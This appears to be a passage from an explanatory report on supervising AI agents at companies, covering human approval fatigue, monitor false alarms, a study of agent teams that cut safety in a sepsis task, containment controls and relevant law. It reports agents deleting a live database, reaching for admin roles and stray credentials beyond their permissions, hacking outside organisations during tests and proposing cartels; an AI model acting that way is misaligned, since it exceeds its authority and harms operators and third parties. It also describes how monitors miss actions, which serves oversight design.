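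Much of this research concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the reviewer can't see the right answer either. Mistakes by agents are often easier to spot. A manager who looks at an order for 4,000 toner cartridges will know something is wrong. In the coding logs, agents fixed most of their visible mistakes only after a programmer objected. The bigger problem with agents may be getting people to check their work.

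### Approving without reading

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, used to ask users by default for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the tool presented for approval, so they don't approve every kind of request as readily.

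Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how often people miss a dangerous request. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. A second AI model that checked the same commands blocked 89% of them. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and let through 6 that testers had refused.

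The testers were not risking their own work, so they may have been less careful than an engineer with a live database. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the automated check its default. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the setting was equally artificial throughout.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and a model graded the harm.

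Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A company that requires a person to approve every action may therefore not have that control in practice.

Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. They seem to move from approving each step to supervising the agent as it works. This seems a better use of their attention, provided the agent's mistakes develop slowly enough for them to interrupt.

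### The cost of false alarms

A company can also have software pick out the actions that people should look at. Suppose its agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones:

real alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alerts = 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

share of alerts that are real = 9 / 209 ≈ 4%

The reviewers have to dismiss about 22 false alarms for every real one, and one harmful action raises no alert. At five minutes each, the 209 alerts take more than 17 hours, enough work for about three people. Spending one minute on each of the 10,000 actions would take far longer, 167 hours. But people who see mostly false alarms may start dismissing alerts out of habit, just as the testers approved requests. If the reviewers recognised only two thirds of the real alerts, the company would stop 6 of the 10 harmful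 actions.

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.4% would reduce this workload by lowering the number of false alerts from 200 to 40. Catching every harmful action would add one real alert and leave all 200 false ones. Anthropic's monitor achieved the 0.4% rate on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions by using a fast filter to flag anything doubtful and a slower reasoning step to check whatever was flagged. The table applies Anthropic's measured rates to the same 10,000 actions, with five minutes of review per alert.

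| Monitor | Alerts a day | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 209 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 17 |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 858 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 72 |
| Anthropic's filter and slower check | 48 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 4 |

The slower check lets through about one more harmful action a day and saves 68 hours of review. Its 17% miss rate is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

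Most of these alerts never reach a person. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to find a safer way to do the job, and the tool prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry by the agent instead of taking five minutes of somebody's time.

The company can also send fewer kinds of action to its reviewers. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, could do lasting damage, and 8 of the 10 harmful actions are among them. If the original monitor checks only these 500, it raises about 7 real alerts and 10 false ones. One person can check 17 alerts properly in an hour and a half. The other two harmful actions go ahead, but the company can undo them when it finds them.

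### Which decisions are worth a person's time?

The main economic objection to human oversight is that requiring a person at every step removes the gain from automation. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that users can't start a large task and walk away if the tool asks them to approve every file change and command. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the automated check produce about 25% more code changes, though those teams may already have been more productive.

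This is a good argument against checking everything, but a company can let review follow the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that an order is bad, *q* the chance that a reviewer catches a bad one, *L* the loss it would cause and *c* the cost of a check. Checking pays for itself when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

If a check costs 2 euros, one order in 1,000 is bad and the manager catches 60% of bad orders, checking an order is worthwhile only if a bad one would lose more than about 3,300 euros. The purchasing agent could then buy toner on its own but would need the manager's approval for a 10,000-euro printer contract. If the manager caught only 13.6% of bad orders, as the testers did with dangerous commands, checking would be worthwhile only for losses above about 14,700 euros. Sending the manager fewer orders might also improve the catch rate.

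An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the agent run alone on his own code but reviews its output when the work affects other teams. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In finance, the FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money or arrange borrowing at speed and scale, as Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. In the survey reported by DIGIT, though, no more than 9% of firms used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to within a year.

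Matching review to the stakes is difficult because a company has to know the stakes beforehand. PocketOS's agent was doing a routine job when it deleted the live database. Setting the level of review by what a command could affect is safer than setting it by how important the task seems. Small losses can also add up. If an agent overcharged 10,000 customers by 1 euro each, no single charge would reach a 3,300-euro threshold, so somebody should also check a random sample of small transactions.

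### Can agents check one another?

Review would be much cheaper if agents did it themselves, but Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams of agents can behave less ethically than one agent working alone. A follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), investigated why this happens and what prevents it.

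In one task, agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, and treatment cost $4,000 each. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would cost $108,000 and exceed the $100,000 budget, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

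The teams' software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than software built by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance limiting misinformation against gaining page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

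Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried review by dedicated reviewers, fellow programmers and the manager, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped the two most capable models somewhat with the sepsis software but was unreliable overall.

Much of the problem was that no agent took responsibility for the whole system. Each programmer finished its own part, and the teams were less likely than a single agent to run the complete program on patient data, notice that it was missing cases and try to fix it. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents. The link was weaker in the recommender task, so diffusion of responsibility probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

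The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. With both changes, teams generally behaved about as safely as a single agent, although Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short in the recommender task. For the sepsis software, naming a lead alone raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average, the specification alone by 15, and the two together by 32. The specification seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work, but it did not make them test more often.

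All the agents were Claude models, and a single agent's choice between safety and cost isn't necessarily right. The teams that caught more patients also spent more on treatment. Still, the finding fits what happened at Knight Capital, where nobody acted on warnings sent to a group. A company that runs agents would probably benefit from naming one person who has to respond to warnings and is allowed to stop the system.

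Monitoring is also getting harder. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening in newer models, some faster than expected.

### Limiting damage that nobody notices

Some precautions work even when no person or monitor notices a problem in time. The simplest is to give an agent only the permissions its job requires. Anthropic describes a case in which its staff asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. A monitor blocked the attempt, but the company would not have had to rely on it if the agent had been unable to assign that role.

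Each agent should also have its own credentials. The company can then cut off one agent without stopping the others, and can tell from its logs which agent did what. Separate credentials don't help if somebody leaves a more powerful one where the agent can find it, as PocketOS did. Anthropic's monitor blocks agents that respond to a failed log-in by searching for other credentials, but it is safer to leave none for them to find.

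A daily spending cap limits the loss to the cap multiplied by the number of days it takes someone to notice. If the purchasing agent can spend 500 euros a day and the manager reviews its orders once a week, the agent can waste at most 3,500 euros between reviews. A cap of 500 euros per order would be much weaker, because the agent could place a hundred orders. The bank or card provider should enforce the cap, since an agent may ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions.

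Staged release limits how many people a new fault can affect. Suppose a company with 100,000 customers updates its support agent, and the update harms one customer in 200. If the company tries the update on 1% of customers first, about 5 people will be harmed instead of 500, and the trial has an over 99% chance of including at least one case. For a fault that affects one customer in 10,000, that chance is only about 10%, so a trial without any cases is poor evidence that rare, serious faults are absent.

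Backups help only if they are out of the agent's reach, unlike PocketOS's, and somebody has practised restoring them. They can't reverse a payment or unsend an email, but a company can delay such actions, for example by holding an agent's letters for an hour before sending them.

The off switch must not depend on the agent or on any software the agent can change. The people on duty also need clear authority to use the switch and a rule about when they must. OpenAI's staff let their test continue after an alert.

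### Limits and kill functions in securities trading

Securities trading has the most mature version of these controls. A US rule, already in force when Knight's router failed, requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The checks must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. EU rules that took effect in 2018 describe the controls in more detail, and most of these controls have a rough equivalent for a purchasing agent.

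| Control in trading | What it does | Equivalent for a purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders priced outside a set range | Block orders far above the last price paid |
| Maximum order size | Blocks orders above a set value or volume | Cap the value of each order |
| Message limit | Restricts how many messages a system can send to an exchange | Limit orders and emails per hour |
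| Execution throttle | Disables a strategy after a set number of repeats until a designated person restarts it | Suspend the agent after 20 orders until the manager restarts it |
| Kill function | Cancels all unfilled orders immediately | Withdraw the agent's credentials and cancel open orders |

The EU rules also require both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk-control function to monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. New algorithms must start under preset limits, such as on the number and value of their orders, which is a form of staged release.

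Automatic limits avoid the weaknesses of human review because they check every order in a fraction of a second and are unaffected by fatigue. They also don't require anyone to work out why an order is wrong, so a price collar blocks an absurd bid whether it came from a software bug, a badly chosen objective or a typing error.

Orders that are each acceptable can still add up to a disaster. A limit on the size of each order might not have stopped Knight Capital's router, but an automatic limit on the firm's total position would have. A kill function can't reverse completed trades, so the firm still has to sell whatever it has already bought.

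Some of what agents do will be harder to limit in this way. A trading order consists of a few standard fields, such as price and quantity, and software can compare each with a limit. An email that promises a customer a refund has no such field. A company can partly solve this by letting the agent pay refunds only through a form where software checks the amount. The agent could still promise 500 euros in an email, and the company would need a monitor or a person to read the email to catch that.

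## What does the law require of operators?

If an automated support agent promises a refund that nobody authorised, the company is usually liable for the promise. Courts and regulators mostly base this on ordinary rules on negligence and consumer protection. Newer laws add duties for particular systems, such as credit scorers, social feeds and pricing software. Most of these duties govern how a company tests, supervises and documents its software, and only a few limit what the software can be set to optimise.

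### Who answers for conduct nobody ordered?

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

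The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns a false statement rather than an agent that took action. But its reasoning extends easily to agents, because negligence doesn't require intent to harm. Under the same reasoning, companies are free to choose their objectives, as long as they take reasonable care over what the software does.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, thinks describing agents as independent actors is an attempt to shield companies from liability. He told a Reuters event in September 2026 that when somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). He also thinks existing law should be enough for now.

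The consultant Markus Brinsa argues in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) that when a company blames a "rogue" agent, it draws attention away from the people who chose the model, connected it to tools and issued its credentials. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database broke its written rules, but it used only access that people had left available to it.

Ferguson went further. According to Brinsa, he claimed that when AI companies said a system had escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit this claim very well, since many of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. But Ferguson's legal conclusion doesn't depend on the claim, because a company can be careless about software that doesn't follow its instructions.

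Brinsa points out that no rule, statute or court decision backs Ferguson's remarks. In April, Ferguson told a Senate committee that the FTC should not become "the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*). By the end of September, however, the agency had confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, 2026, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*). It has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The first test of Ferguson's position may therefore involve developers rather than the businesses that use their models.

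The FTC has published a proposed policy statement on AI objectives and invited comments on it until 31 July 2026. Under the proposal, a company might be guilty of deception if it secretly skewed its AI's answers to serve an ideological aim. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* adds that the proposal also lists profit as a motive. On that reading, a shop that describes its shopping assistant as impartial might break the law by secretly instructing it to favour products with high margins. The proposal restricts an AI's objective only where customers are misled, so the shop could presumably keep the instruction if it told them about it.

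### Proving intent and dividing the blame

Some laws apply only to intentional acts. The main US law against hacking, for example, covers a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authority. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, who agrees that agents are not independent of their creators but considers hacking laws poorly suited to them. If an agent breaks into a supplier's system to get a better price, its operator may not have known, and the law does not recognise intent in software. A company could therefore escape a hacking charge in such a case, even though it could be liable for a much less serious error, such as a mistaken refund promise.

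This gives managers a reason to keep their instructions vague. A manager who types "maximise profit" and asks no questions will be hard to convict of intending a fraud. Conviction becomes easier if the manager has seen logs of the agent lying to suppliers and left it running, because many laws treat knowingly ignoring a risk almost as seriously as intending the harm. Reading the logs therefore creates legal risk for the manager, but failing to read them could make the company liable for negligence.

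Lack of intent is less of a defence in civil law. The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone, and the advertising lawyers at Davis+Gilbert expect regulators to treat AI decisions as company decisions, according to Kumar's *Agentic AI in advertising*.

Deciding which company should pay is harder. Brinsa gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to deal with a complaint, wanting only a draft reply. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. The agent emails private information to the customer. The employee's request was harmless, and either company could have prevented the disclosure.

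Ferguson's record suggests that he would often hold the operator responsible. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that a developer is responsible for a customer's misuse only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in December 2025. Developers' contracts also often cap what they owe their customers, so an operator may bear most of a loss that began with a fault in the model.

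European law puts more of the burden on developers, at least for harm to individuals. New product-liability rules cover software and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A developer can be liable for a defect without having been careless, and a court can presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. But the rules cover only injury, damage to private property and lost personal data, so a business that lost its own database could not claim under them. In 2025, the EU dropped a separate proposal on liability for AI.

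### What the EU AI Act asks of operators

The EU's AI Act calls the developer a provider and the operator a deployer. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are classified mainly by their use.

| Business system | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Scoring people's creditworthiness | Yes, except to detect fraud |
| Filtering or ranking job applicants | Yes |
| Monitoring workers' performance | Yes |
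| Pricing life or health insurance | Yes |
| Pricing hotel rooms | No |
| Ranking a social feed | No, but the Digital Services Act applies |
| Answering support tickets or buying supplies | Normally no |

An operator can move a system into the high-risk category by changing what it is used for. A company that uses a general-purpose chat model to screen job applicants may also take on the developer's duties, which are much more demanding than a deployer's.

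The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the developer's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must monitor the system and, if the system presents a serious risk, suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants that it is using the system on them. Lenders and life and health insurers must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it.

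These duties govern the process around the system. They rely on overseers to catch its mistakes, and experiments on human review give good reason to doubt that overseers can. They also would not necessarily have exposed the fault in the US hospital score that predicted cost instead of illness. A hospital could have trained its reviewers and kept perfect logs without anyone asking whether cost was the right target. The assessment of fundamental rights comes closer to exposing such a fault, because it requires an operator to identify which groups the system might harm.

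The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. On that timetable, deployers do not yet have to meet them as of December 2026.

Meanwhile, lenders must still comply with EU data-protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Since August 2026, developers have also had to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

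Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect is enough, a company could break this rule without intending to manipulate anyone. The simulated therapist that learned to encourage drug use among its most susceptible users would be a plausible case. A feed that only takes up people's evenings probably would not cause enough harm for the ban to apply.

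### The dispute over testing

The Act's first major enforcement test concerns developers. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. Its questions to developers include whether models can break out of the environments they run in.

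The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers both incidents, since they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

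The wording of the exemption offers some support to both sides. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and agents that run code on another company's servers are acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape does not fit that definition well. The Commission may have a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face and which OpenAI also sells. If that model was already on the market in July, an exemption for unreleased models is hard to apply to it.

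An operator that rents a model can't inspect its training, so it depends on somebody else being able to ask how the developer tested the model. The operator has an interest in the answer even though it would not pay the fines. These rules concern the developer's risk management and do not prescribe what a model should be trained to pursue.

### Rules for feeds

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain in plain language which factors matter most in their recommendations and why. Under this rule, Facebook could have kept using its formula but would have had to disclose that comments counted for much more than likes, though probably not the exact points for each.

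Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. Every year, they must assess whether their services, including their recommender systems, create serious risks, for example to elections, public health or users' well-being. If so, they must take reasonable measures to reduce those risks, such as changing the recommender. Independent auditors check their compliance, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

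A platform may be unable to meet its duty to reduce risks without changing its ranker's objective. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. It cited the app's highly personalised recommender, along with features such as endless scrolling, and said that TikTok would need to adapt the recommender. TikTok rejected the finding. Even if the final decision went against the company, its engineers would still have to work out which objective would be acceptable.

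### Rules for pricing software

US competition law prohibits agreements to fix prices, so regulators have focused on software that several competitors share. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that RealPage collected confidential data from competing landlords and used it to help them keep rents up.

A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage from using competitors' confidential data to set rents, and would let it train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices. These terms restrict the software's inputs and some of its rules, but a landlord could still use it to maximise revenue. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

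Several recent state laws address pricing software directly:

| State law | In force since | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| New York, personalised prices | November 2025 | Requires sellers to disclose that an algorithm set a price using the customer's personal data |
| New York, rents | December 2025 | Bans landlords from using software that coordinates rents among competing owners |
| California, all industries | January 2026 | Bans the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and bans coercing others to adopt its prices |

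The New York disclosure law does not restrict the system's objective, and the other two laws restrict coordination between companies. None of the three prevents a company from maximising its own profit. PYMNTS reported from a Senate hearing in April 2026 that the FTC is also exploring rules and guidance on using personal data to tailor prices.

A gap in the law remains where competitors use separate software. If two hotels each run their own learning algorithm, and the algorithms settle at high prices as Calvano's did, the hotels share no software and have made no agreement to prosecute. Collusion between language models might be easier to detect, because agents in simulations have proposed cartels to one another by email. A court would then have to decide whether software can make an agreement on behalf of companies that never asked for one. The reasoning in *Moffatt* suggests that a company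 can't disown such emails just because a machine wrote them, but the tribunal was not applying competition law.

### Guidance for banks and for agents

US banks have had guidance on the risks of models since 2011. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other federal bank regulators replaced it with a shorter version that gives banks more freedom to match their checks to the importance of each model. The new guidance, which is not legally binding, recommends that people sufficiently independent of a model's developers challenge its assumptions, test its results and keep monitoring it in use.

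This comes closer to examining the objective than most of the AI Act's duties for deployers, because reviewers are supposed to ask whether a model's design suits its purpose. A good reviewer of a credit scorer should notice, for example, that its data leave out rejected applicants. But the bank still chooses the purpose. The new guidance also excludes generative AI and agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly, so a bank's credit scorer falls under more detailed guidance than an agent that writes to the bank's customers.

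Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is voluntary. It advises companies to decide which tasks suit an agent and to limit the agent's tools and data before deployment. It also advises them to name the people responsible for the agent, require human approval for risky or irreversible actions, and check whether that approval works in practice. It further recommends testing how the agent uses its tools and whether it follows company policy, releasing it gradually, monitoring it, and training the people who work with it.

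For the purchasing agent, this would mean a restricted budget, a named manager and a separate approval for large contracts. Those measures would limit the damage from a bad objective, and policy tests might reveal some of its effects. The framework does not specify which objective a company should choose, so a support desk could follow all of its advice and still instruct its agent to minimise open tickets.
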